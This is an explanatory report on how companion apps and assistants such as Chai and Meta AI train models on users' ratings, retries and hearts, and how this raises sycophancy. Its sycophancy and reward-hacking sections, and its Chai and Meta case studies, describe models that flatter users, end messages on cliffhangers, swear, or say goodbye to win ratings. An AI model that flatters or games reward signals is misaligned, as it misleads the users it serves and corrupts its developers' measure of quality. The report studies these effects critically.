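# What thumbs-up ratings in companion apps teach the models trained on them

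## How a companion app turns ratings into training

Companion apps let people chat with an AI friend, partner or fictional character, mainly for company or entertainment. Replika and Character AI are two well-known examples. The user picks or invents a character, the app sends the character's description and the conversation so far to a language model, and the model writes the character's next message. Some of the firms behind these apps are small deployers, meaning they adapt an existing model for their own product and have little staff or money for safety tests or for paying people to judge answers. But they do have users who rate messages, ask for better ones, and come back or leave.

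Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report that 20.2% of the 2,002 UK adults they surveyed in December 2025 had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, 44% did so at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, so the true shares may be lower. In the United States, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults have tried one and 8% describe themselves as frequent users. The two surveys found similar shares of regular users, though they differ considerably on how many people have ever tried a companion. Regular users matter more for training because someone who chats every evening leaves far more ratings than someone who tried the app once.

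### What users leave behind

A user signal is anything a user does in the app that can serve as a training label. Some signals are explicit ratings, where the user deliberately judges one message. Others are behavioural, where the company infers the user's opinion of a message from what they did next.

| Signal | What the user does | What it records | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Marks a message good or bad | A yes-or-no verdict | Mood, or a wish to steer the story |
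| Star | Scores a message, often from 1 to 5 | A verdict with a degree | Personal habits in using the scale |
| Heart | Adds a heart to a message | Approval or affection | Politeness towards the character |
| Retry | Asks for a different answer | The answer fell short | Curiosity about the alternatives |
| Edit | Rewrites the character's message | A fault, and the user's own repair | A change of mind about the plot |
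| Reply | Writes back | The message did not end the chat | An argument, or a question left hanging |
| Return | Opens the app again another day | Something about the app drew the user back | Habit, loneliness, a notification |

Explicit ratings are fairly clear but scarce. Chai Research, which trains on its users' signals, reported that users rated about 1% of its app's messages and asked for a retry on about 20%. A company that relies on thumbs ratings therefore learns from the few users who like to give them. Retries come from far more users, but the company has to guess why they asked for them.

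Meta has also used hearts as a training signal, but a heart can only show approval. A message without one may have bored the user, or the user may never add hearts to anything. Retries and edits contain more information than they appear to, because each leaves two texts for the same point in the conversation, one the user discarded and one the user kept. A company can store only a mark against the discarded text, or it can keep both and treat them as a comparison.

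A user's return to the app is the hardest signal to attribute to a particular message. Someone who is still chatting after a month has read hundreds of messages, and the company can't tell from the log which of them mattered. Retention, the share of new users still active after a set number of days, is better suited to comparing whole versions of an app. So are broader measures of engagement (how often, how long and how regularly people use the app). A company can compare versions with an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users to them at random.

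### From a tap to a score

Suppose a user tells her companion that she is going to quit her job tomorrow without another one lined up, and asks what it thinks. The companion answers that she is the bravest person it knows and that her boss never deserved her, and she taps the thumbs-up.

The app logs each rating with the answer and the conversation that led up to it, because the same sentence can be kind in one chat and reckless in another. The company then labels a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. For star ratings it has to pick a cut-off, such as four stars or more for a 1, and it has to decide whether a retry counts as a 0. It must also choose what to do with the great majority of messages, which nobody rated. If it drops them, the model learns only from messages that users chose to rate. If it counts them as mildly bad, it marks down a lot of good conversation.

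With enough labelled messages the company can train a reward model, which predicts how an answer will be rated. In its usual form this is a language model with one extra layer that turns a conversation and a candidate answer into a single number, the reward r. For labels of the good-or-bad kind, the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) converts that number into a predicted probability of a thumbs-up. A reward of 0 means 50%, a reward of 1 means 73% and a reward of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, where z is the label:

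loss = −[z · log σ(r) + (1 − z) · log(1 − σ(r))]

If the user tapped thumbs-up and the reward model had predicted a 90% chance of that, the loss is about 0.1. If it had predicted a 10% chance, the loss would be about 2.3, and training would shift the model's parameters much further. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on these methods, gives this kind of loss for answers marked correct or incorrect, as in mathematics. The arithmetic is the same for thumbs ratings, but z now stands for whether one person felt like tapping thumbs-up at the time, rather than whether an answer was correct.

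Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no user has seen. This makes it useful, but it also means that any pattern it learned from the log now applies to every conversation on the platform. For example, it might have learned to give higher scores to answers that are warm, long, or on the user's side.

### The same step with recruited raters

Unlike companion apps, large AI developers built their assistants using judgments from recruited raters who work under written guidelines. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects the raters' judgments and trains a reward model to predict them, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

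Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer buys human ratings. The developer and a data company agree on very detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The data then arrives in weekly batches, and the early ones serve mainly to calibrate the raters. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000, and a serious effort can cost millions. Many newcomers therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. A company can also avoid the expense by using thumbs ratings from its own users.

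A recruited rater typically sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The interface may offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to a plain choice. To turn choices into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

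P(A preferred to B) = σ(r of A − r of B)

loss = −log σ(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected answer)

The subtraction matters for companion apps because it removes the effect of anything the two answers share. Both answered the same prompt and were judged by the same rater, so a charming prompt or a generous rater can't raise one score above the other. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so there is nothing to subtract. Some people approve of nearly everything and some scenes please nearly everyone, and in both cases the answer on the screen gets the credit. If the generous users are also the ones whose characters flatter them most, the reward model will learn to score flattery higher partly because those users rate generously.

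In a companion app, the person who writes the prompt is always the one who rates the answer. Lambert mentions that the RLHF researcher John Schulman has asked whether the same person should do both, given the risk of sycophancy. The user rating the reply about her resignation has had a bad week and has just been told she is brave, whereas a recruited rater would have a page of guidelines and no stake in the outcome.

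Recruited raters also reward sycophancy, which Lambert counts among the biases that reflect human judgment itself and that rating guidelines often omit. User signals have advantages, too. A rater following guidelines is not obviously a better judge of a love story than the person it was written for. RLHF also works best on judgments of answers from the current model or a close relative, which an app's log supplies automatically but a developer would otherwise have to arrange specially.

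### Putting the score to work

**Best-of-N** is the simplest way to use a reward model. For each message, the app generates N candidate answers, scores them all and shows the user the one with the highest score. The language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. A small deployer can therefore use this method with a model it can't retrain, and can switch it off the same day. However, generating N answers to every message takes more computing time and can slow the reply.

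**Supervised fine-tuning** changes the model's weights to reflect the preference. In one version, called rejection sampling, the company generates many answers to each of a large set of prompts (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more), keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and trains the model to imitate them. It can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Keeping the best overall favours prompts that easily get high scores, which in a companion app could well be the affectionate scenes. A company can also skip the reward model and fine-tune directly on messages that users liked.

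**KTO**, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs no reward model either. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for single answers that someone has marked good or bad, which is exactly the form in which thumbs arrive. For each logged answer the method takes two probabilities, the one that the model in training gives to the answer and the one that the original model gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio acts as an implied reward, r. Training then tries to raise the following value, in which k sets how steep the curve is and z₀ is a reference point:

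value of an answer marked good = weight × σ(k(r − z₀))

value of an answer marked bad = weight × σ(k(z₀ − r))

The reference point, z₀, estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the original. If the model makes a liked answer more probable through a change that affects all its answers, z₀ rises too and the value stays the same. To raise the value, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes people as valuing gains and losses relative to a reference point.

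KTO's curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose label clashes badly with the model's current tendencies has little influence on training. This protects against mistaken taps, though Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the method can also ignore important data that is hard to learn. The weights can correct for lopsided feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples together carry between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones. If an app collects ten thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, equal weights would train the model almost entirely on approval, so each thumbs-down should count for about seven to ten thumbs-up.

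**Reinforcement learning** is the last stage of the standard recipe. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. This is the most demanding option, and Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it as often slow and quite unstable in practice. It also needs a constraint to keep the model from drifting, because a model trained only to maximize reward can end up producing bad text that still gets high scores.

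### The penalty for drifting

The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from the original model. Instead of maximising reward, training maximises

average reward − β × drift

Drift here means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the models are identical and increases as they become less alike. β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes drift. The lower β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point to increase reward.

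This problem has an exact solution, and a short argument leads to it. Take two possible answers, A and B, and move a sliver of probability from B to A. The gain is the difference in their rewards. The cost is β times the difference in how far each has already moved, measured by log(new/old). At the best possible balance the gain and the cost are equal for every pair of answers, and that can hold only if

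new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this as the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. Real training runs only approximate it. It is still the best guide to the direction in which a given reward pulls a model, and to how hard.

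### A mild preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose 30% of the answers the original model might give the user who wants to resign are flattering and 70% are more candid. Suppose too that the reward model always scores a flattering answer above a candid one.

Under best-of-4, she gets a candid answer only if all four drafts are candid. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so she gets flattery 76% of the time. With sixteen drafts, her chance of a candid answer falls to about 0.3%.

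The drift penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward gap. Suppose flattery earns 1 point more than candour, and the original odds of flattery are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies those odds by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, which gives 3.2 to 1. At β = 2, it multiplies them by exp(1/2), about 1.65, which gives 0.71 to 1.

| Method | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| Original model | 30% |
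| Best-of-4 | 76% |
| Best-of-16 | over 99% |
| Drift penalty, β = 2 | 41% |
| Drift penalty, β = 1 | 54% |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.5 | 76% |

Even a slight preference for flattery can have this effect. If users prefer the flattering answer in only 55 of 100 comparisons, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is just 0.2. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. So if nothing else separates the candidates, a 55-to-45 preference in the labels raises flattery to the same 76% as a unanimous one. Under the drift penalty, a small gap has a small effect only if β is large relative to the gap. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.2 also raises flattery to 76%.

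The example leaves out other things that affect ratings, such as wit, length and fidelity to the character. A dull flattering answer may lose to a funny candid one, so the 76% for best-of-4 is an upper limit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, under both methods, stronger optimisation makes a trait more common when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. A few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can therefore make flattery more common, even when it scores no better than candour on average.

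How much the trained model flatters also depends on the base model. In Shapira and colleagues' formula for the drift penalty, the change in a trait depends on how evenly the original model was split between showing it and not showing it. If that model flattered in 1% of cases instead of 30%, the setting that gave 76% would give about 7%, and best-of-4 would give about 4%.

Repeated rounds, by contrast, increase flattery. If the company fine-tunes its model on the winners of best-of-4 and the model learns to match them, its first drafts flatter 76% of the time. Running best-of-4 on this new model raises the share to over 99%, the same as running best-of-16 on the original. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this if each round measures drift from the previous round's model, which may seem natural to a company that retrains regularly. Two rounds at β = 0.5 raise the share from 30% to 76% and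 then to 96%, even though neither round moves the model further than its penalty allows.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

The flattery in the example is one form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. For their mathematics, Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly, as how often a model endorses a false belief that the user has signalled. That can be checked against the facts, but most companion chats contain little to check. Whether to resign tomorrow, for example, has no verifiable answer. Other forms of sycophancy matter more in these chats, including emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and avoidance of pushback, which Shapira and colleagues mention only in passing. Whether a compliment is sycophantic also depends on the situation. Compliments from a character in a love story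 are what the user came for, but the same compliments would be sycophantic in response to a plan to stop taking medication.

Reward hacking means raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. If a company treats replies as a sign of good conversation, a model can get more of them by ending each message on a cliffhanger. A character can also beg for thumbs-ups if the company counts those. Lambert's RLHF Book describes the reward as at best a proxy, which leaves training prone to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the thing it stood for has stopped improving.

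Whether flattery counts as reward hacking depends on what the company wanted its reward model's score to measure. If the score was meant to predict ratings, and users do give more thumbs-ups to flattery, then the reward model is accurate and the training has worked. The same behaviour is a hack if the score was meant to measure how well the app serves its users. Collecting more ratings helps correct a reward model that has misjudged what users like, but if users really do reward flattery, more ratings only make the model better at predicting those ratings.

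## Chai's live experiments on a companion platform

The fullest public account of a small deployer training on its own users' signals comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that other users have created. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes live tests of several signals on the app. The study is dated, since its chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, and Chai has since changed both its models and its methods. But it tested both explicit ratings and behavioural signals on real users, whom the company assigned to groups at random.

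### How the tests worked

Chai first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made the model bland. It then kept the chatbot's weights fixed and trained separate reward models on the app's log to pick each reply by best-of-4. The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The smallest had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size.

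These reward models use only a short stretch at the end of each conversation. Extending their input from the last 128 tokens (word fragments) to the last 256 lengthened conversations by 2.65%, but extending it to 512 brought no further gain. The last 256 tokens are roughly 200 words, which is enough to judge whether a reply fits the scene. But if a user mentioned yesterday that she had stopped taking her medication, the reward model would score today's replies without that information.

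Chai preferred its log to paid annotators partly because of the cost. It also argued that annotators would be inaccurate, since it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct. The log was also large. The app sent about 70 million messages a day, and users responded with 14 million retries, 2.1 million edits and 700,000 star ratings, and ended about 6 million conversations. The study used 50 million logged messages, each stored with the preceding conversation.

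In a typical test, which lasted about twelve hours, Chai gave one group of users GPT-J alone and another group GPT-J with a reward model. If the reward model beat the previous best, Chai ran a second test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and recorded who was still active over the next thirty days.

### Mean conversation length

Chai judged the twelve-hour tests by mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in one conversation. This was a quick substitute for retention, Chai's main goal, which takes a month to measure, and a bad model can spoil the app for the users who test it.

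Average conversation length was an awkward measure because a few very long conversations can move it more than any change to the chatbot does, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. On 25 October 2022, the app logged 531,044 conversations. Half lasted ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% ran past 500 messages and 0.1% past 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

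This makes the average more stable, but it also excludes the heaviest use. If a better model lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation drops out of the count and the average can fall. Free users also had a limit of 70 messages a day. A gain in mean conversation length therefore mostly reflects short and medium-length chats getting longer. It is poor evidence about people who talk to a character for hours, the group one would study for signs of dependence.

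### What each label achieved

The continuation label lengthened conversations most. It marked a chatbot message as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as bad otherwise. With K = 2, the best setting, a conversation with ten chatbot messages yields eight good examples and two bad ones. Every chatbot message in the log gets a label without any extra effort from users. But the label is crude, because the last two chatbot messages of every conversation count as bad whether the user was bored, fell asleep or had used up the day's free messages.

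A reward model trained on 12 million messages with continuation labels lengthened conversations by about 51%. Across training sets of 62,000 to 24 million messages, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points, while making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5. Relying on more data suits a company with many users and little money, because its users add messages to the log every day.

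The retry label marks a message as bad if the user asked for another one and as good if not. Training a reward model on 12 million messages labeled this way lengthened conversations by about 21%. Irvine and colleagues were not surprised that continuation labels lengthened them more. Those labels train a reward model to predict almost exactly what mean conversation length measures, so they were likely to do better on that metric.

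Star ratings did worse. The app asked users to rate 5% of messages from one to four stars. Of the ratings they gave, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% were three, 3.1% were two and 1.6% were one. Irvine and colleagues tried all three possible cut-offs for turning the stars into good-or-bad labels.

| Message counts as good with | Share of ratings that pass | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|---|
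| Two stars or more | 98.4% | +8.70% (± 2.54) |
| Three stars or more | 95.1% | +9.81% (± 2.57) |
| Four stars | 84.3% | +1.24% (± 2.47) |

Predicting four stars had no detectable effect. For comparison, adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%.

The likely reason is that the two cut-offs count different messages as bad. Under the four-star rule, about 70% of the bad examples are three-star ratings, many presumably from strict raters who liked the message well enough. A reward model trained on those labels mostly learns to separate good messages from very good ones, or strict users from generous ones. With the cut-off at three stars, the bad examples are messages rated one or two stars. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding these messages matters more than pursuing four-star ones. The same may well hold for thumbs in an app where nearly every rating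 is positive, and the rare thumbs-down would then be the more informative signal.

Star ratings were also scarce. If about 1% of the 50 million logged messages had a rating, the models trained on stars had roughly half a million examples. The trend for continuation labels suggests that cutting the data from 12 million examples to half a million would lower the result by about 16 percentage points. So scarcity probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between stars and continuation labels.

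### Thirty days with three labels

Irvine and colleagues then ran three reward models for thirty days, each on its own group of new users. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, one whether the user would accept the message without a retry, and one whether both would happen. All three used the smallest GPT-2. The changes below are relative to a fourth group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
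|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The study gives only relative changes in retention. If 10 in 100 new users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, the combined label would have raised that to 13.

Continuation is the best label for increasing conversation length, and no-retry is hardly worth using for that purpose, but no-retry is twice as good as continuation for improving retention. This is partly because the two measures count users differently. Mean conversation length is an average over conversations, so a person who has forty of them in a month counts forty times, while retention counts each person once, however little they write on day 30. A better model can even lower the average length if it keeps casual users who would otherwise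 have quit, because their short chats enter the average.

The labels may also favour different messages. A reply that ends on a question or a cliffhanger is likely to get an answer that night. Whether the user returns the next week probably depends more on whether they enjoyed the conversation, and a retry is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction. But if the no-retry model worked by showing users fewer messages they disliked, retries should have fallen most in its group. They fell slightly more in the continuation group, which weakens this explanation. Irvine and colleagues did not investigate further.

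The order at the top of the retention ranking is uncertain because the combined label leads no-retry by 5.6 points, not much more than the margin of error on either figure. The 12.6-point gap between no-retry and continuation is harder to attribute to chance.

These results also expose a weakness in Chai's testing routine. Normally a reward model had to beat the previous best on conversation length to reach the thirty-day test. The no-retry model's 3.6% gain would have been too small to pass, and Chai would not have learned how the model affected retention. Measuring retention after a day or two would also have been a poor substitute, because all three reward models' advantage kept growing through the month.

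### What the study leaves open

Chai didn't update the chatbot's weights, so every gain came from choosing among four replies that GPT-J might have written anyway. Such selection can't give a chatbot a new habit. Drawing sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but Chai stayed with four because of the cost and delay. Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

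Results from separate tests are not directly comparable, because Chai ran them at different times of day and year, on a changing population of users, and with different reward models. The result for continuation was 51% in one test and 23.6% in another, so comparing the 51% with the 9.81% for stars does not show that continuation is five times as good.

Chai also seems to have released the paper without checking the text closely. It has an "X" in place of the gain from K = 2 and another in place of the size of a training set. One table of results appears twice, though the main figures are all there.

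A more serious omission is that Irvine and colleagues did not compare the replies that the reward models chose with the ones they rejected. The chosen replies could have been funnier, more flattering, more sexual or longer. The study also did not measure whether the replies were honest, whether users became dependent on the app, or whether they felt better or worse for using it. People might return more often because the conversations had improved or because they were finding it harder to stop, and the retention figures would look the same in either case.

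### Training on users' edits

Another Chai paper from the same spring did change the chatbot's weights. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J on messages that users had rewritten. They started from a GPT-J that Chai had already trained on tamer literature. They trained one version on all the edits and another only on edits that passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They trained a third on all the edits but added a filter that blocked unsafe replies before the user saw them.

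| Version of GPT-J | Safety score | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on novels | 50.5% | baseline |
| Further trained on tamer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on filtered edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All edits, with a filter on replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The safety score is the average probability that a reply is safe, according to an automatic classifier of toxic language. Lu and colleagues present the results as good news for moderation, because the version with the highest retention had a filter. But training on all the users' edits lowered the safety score from 60.0% to 45.7%, below that of the original model, and doubled the gain in retention. Removing the unsafe edits reduced that larger gain by a quarter.

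Lu and colleagues concede that fine-tuning on users' suggestions may have done more for retention than safe design did. Filtering also left fewer edits to learn from, which confounds the comparison, and the paper gives neither group sizes nor margins of error. Still, this is a direct example of a small deployer's model picking up an unwanted trait from its users' corrections while the company's main measure of success rose.

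In June 2023, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues reported in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* that Chai frequently retrained its base model on recent conversations and could use ratings and suggested replies to keep its reward model up to date.

To track safety, Chai measured the share of words in all conversations that appeared on a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. But a word count can't detect flattery or bad advice. It would not flag a character that cheers on the user who plans to resign tomorrow without another job, and it might count a careful reply to someone who mentions suicide as unsafe.

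### From replies to votes

By January 2024 Chai was using its reward model with several chatbots at once. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the app picked one of three chatbots at random for each reply. The chatbots had 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the chosen one could see the whole conversation, including the other two's replies. Over thirty days this mixture had higher engagement than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model with 175 billion parameters that needed about twenty times as much computation. Each of the three did worse than GPT-3.5 when it ran alone, so the mixing helped. It is harder to judge how much user signals contributed, because all three chatbots always selected their replies with the kind of reward model Chai used in 2023.

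Chai also let outside developers submit chatbots to the app. Chai Research's *Chai Prize* describes a competition in which users who had agreed to share their conversations tried the submissions. After a certain number of messages, or when the user left the chat, the app asked for a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. Developers could read this feedback next to the anonymised conversation. Chai Research's *Chaiverse* advertised a $1 million prize for those who reached the top of a leaderboard. Each rating applied to a whole conversation instead of one message, and it influenced training indirectly, since developers could see what users liked, adjust their models and submit them again.

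Around the start of 2025, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, described a faster version in a Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. Users now saw two replies from different models and picked the better one. About 5,000 replies were enough to rank a model, and Chai was testing 20 to 50 models a day. The wait for a result had dropped from thirty days to about three hours. Comparing two replies avoids the problem of generous users, but each vote is still a judgment made at one moment, and in 2023 the quick measure had ranked the labels differently than retention did.

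Beauchamp described two things that win users' votes. He said that users find it funny when the AI swears, and that he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to swear. He raised this as a problem because the gain may be superficial, and it is a plain example of reward hacking. He also recalled noticing, in the company's early days, that people loved it when the AI complimented them. These are a founder's impressions, not measurements, but he has had an unusually good view of what users choose.

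Chai was still using the old continuation label. According to Beauchamp, the app generated 16 candidate responses to each message and scored them with a reward model, which in its simplest form predicted whether the user would reply. By then Chai was also training its chatbots' weights, using methods that included Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

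### Chai in 2025 and 2026

Chai's research has since moved beyond choosing among four replies from a small model. Its *Applied Research* lists RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and best-of-N among its methods, and gives monetization and engagement as examples of metrics that rise when the AI improves. In its latest training work, Chai applied three reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. These algorithms score several answers to the same prompt against one another. Chai reports that the model kept improving as the company increased computing power tenfold. Its summary does not identify the source of the reward, so it is unclear how much this training relies on user signals.

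Chai is no longer short of money. *Conversation with CHAI AI*, a company press release that PR Newswire carried in July 2026, reports revenue of over $100 million a year and a staff of around 15.

Chai's recent safety statements deal mainly with prohibited content and users in crisis. In February, Chai Research (2026) said that its protocols reflected the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and that it followed guidelines from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The July press release, issued while Apple was reviewing the app for its App Store, describes red teaming, in which staff try to get past the app's safeguards, and a new "AI governance system", but gives no measurements. On its safety page, Chai Research describes age checks by an outside firm and systems designed to refuse sexually explicit and self-harm content. These filters would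 not stop a character from flattering a lonely user or pleading with her to stay longer, and a reward model that predicts replies could well score both highly.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found gaps even in Chai's handling of prohibited content. Chai did not check outputs from all the models behind its service, and it did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Like the other companion services eSafety examined, it also lacked robust age assurance.

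## Training general assistants on hearts and thumbs

Chai's experiments showed how selecting replies with user signals affected engagement, but revealed little about how the replies changed. Meta and OpenAI, both much larger companies, have published more about that. Meta trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions and then looked at what the trained models wrote. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the training of ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the updated model within days. Neither product is a companion app, though some people use them for company, and both firms had safeguards that a small deployer usually lacks.

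### Meta's case for using hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that standard RLHF assumes recruited raters want what users want. Raters follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals, circumstances and values, so a model could become very good at satisfying raters without becoming any better for users. The Meta team wanted to learn from users directly. It treated hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction, without claiming that they measured it.

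The team looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, it compared users' first-day ratings with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. When the share of replies a user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in the share given a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

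These differences are small. If 40 in 100 users who heart none of their replies stay, about 42 in 100 of those who heart 10% of replies would. The figures are also only correlations. People who enjoy the assistant probably give more hearts and come back more, so a model that gets more hearts from them won't necessarily keep them any longer. Chai tested this more directly by measuring retention in randomly assigned groups, while Meta reports only hearts from its live test.

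### From hearts to a reward model

Meta AI users give a heart by holding down on a message and picking the emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so Han and colleagues oversampled hearted messages until they made up 10% of a million training examples. They labeled all the other messages 0, including any that users had enjoyed without reacting. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the assistant's reply. They trained the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3, on hearts with the same good-or-bad loss that suits thumbs.

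The team tested the reward model on 5,000 later conversations. It would score a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. But the two messages come from different conversations, so the model may partly be recognising situations in which people tend to give hearts. That is easier than telling which of two replies to the same person is better.

Han and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether labels for single answers can teach a model to compare answers. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had chosen between two answers to each prompt. They discarded one answer from each pair at random and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

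This is encouraging for a company that has only thumbs to learn from, but the experiment left out a large part of the difficulty. Its labels came from comparisons, so each prompt was equally likely to get a good or a bad label. In a live app's log, generous users and popular scenes account for far more of the good labels.

The reward model predicted hearts very well. The team used it to score ten versions of the assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version had gone live. None of the ten had been trained on hearts, so this showed that the reward model could judge ordinary updates, but not that its scores would stay reliable once a model was being trained to raise them. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict this way.

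### Three versions of the assistant

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using three rewards. One predicted how helpful expert annotators would find an answer, one penalised unsafe answers, and one predicted hearts. The helpfulness reward always had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which made up 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight.

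In each round, the model wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, and training moved the model towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. A run took one to two days on 256 high-end GPUs. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
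|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lighter weight and by 28% with the heavier one. The 28% rise amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages, or one in every 3,600. Most people who like a reply never react to it, so the extra hearts may still reflect a wider improvement, but the experiment can't show whether there was one.

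The margin of error runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the heavier weight and from 7 to 187 for the lighter one. Han and colleagues calculated these margins as if every prompt were independent. One user can leave many hearts, so the true margins are probably wider, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the lighter weight on hearts and 16% with the heavier one. These percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the larger drop, from 1.53 to 1.28, means that the helpfulness reward model would pick the original version's answer over the heavily heart-trained version's about 56% of the time. That loss is modest but spread over every kind of request. The rate of unsafe answers rose by about 1.4 points with the lighter weight and did not rise further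 with the heavier one.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The most visible change was in tone. An automatic sentiment classifier rated the heart-trained models' replies as more positive, and the Meta team found that they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The replies didn't get longer, although this kind of training often lengthens them. The team had checked beforehand that its reward model had little preference for length.

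Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question and said "bye" much more often. The version with the heavier weight sometimes said it at every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the assistant wished them well and said goodbye.

The habit of saying goodbye came from the point in a conversation when people leave hearts. A user gets what she needed and thanks the assistant, the assistant wishes her a lovely day, and she taps the heart before leaving. She may be thanking it for the whole conversation, or just being polite, but the log attaches the heart to the farewell. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, but it couldn't learn from the heart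 labels that a farewell is only welcome when someone is leaving. Training then favoured drafts that sounded like the end of a conversation.

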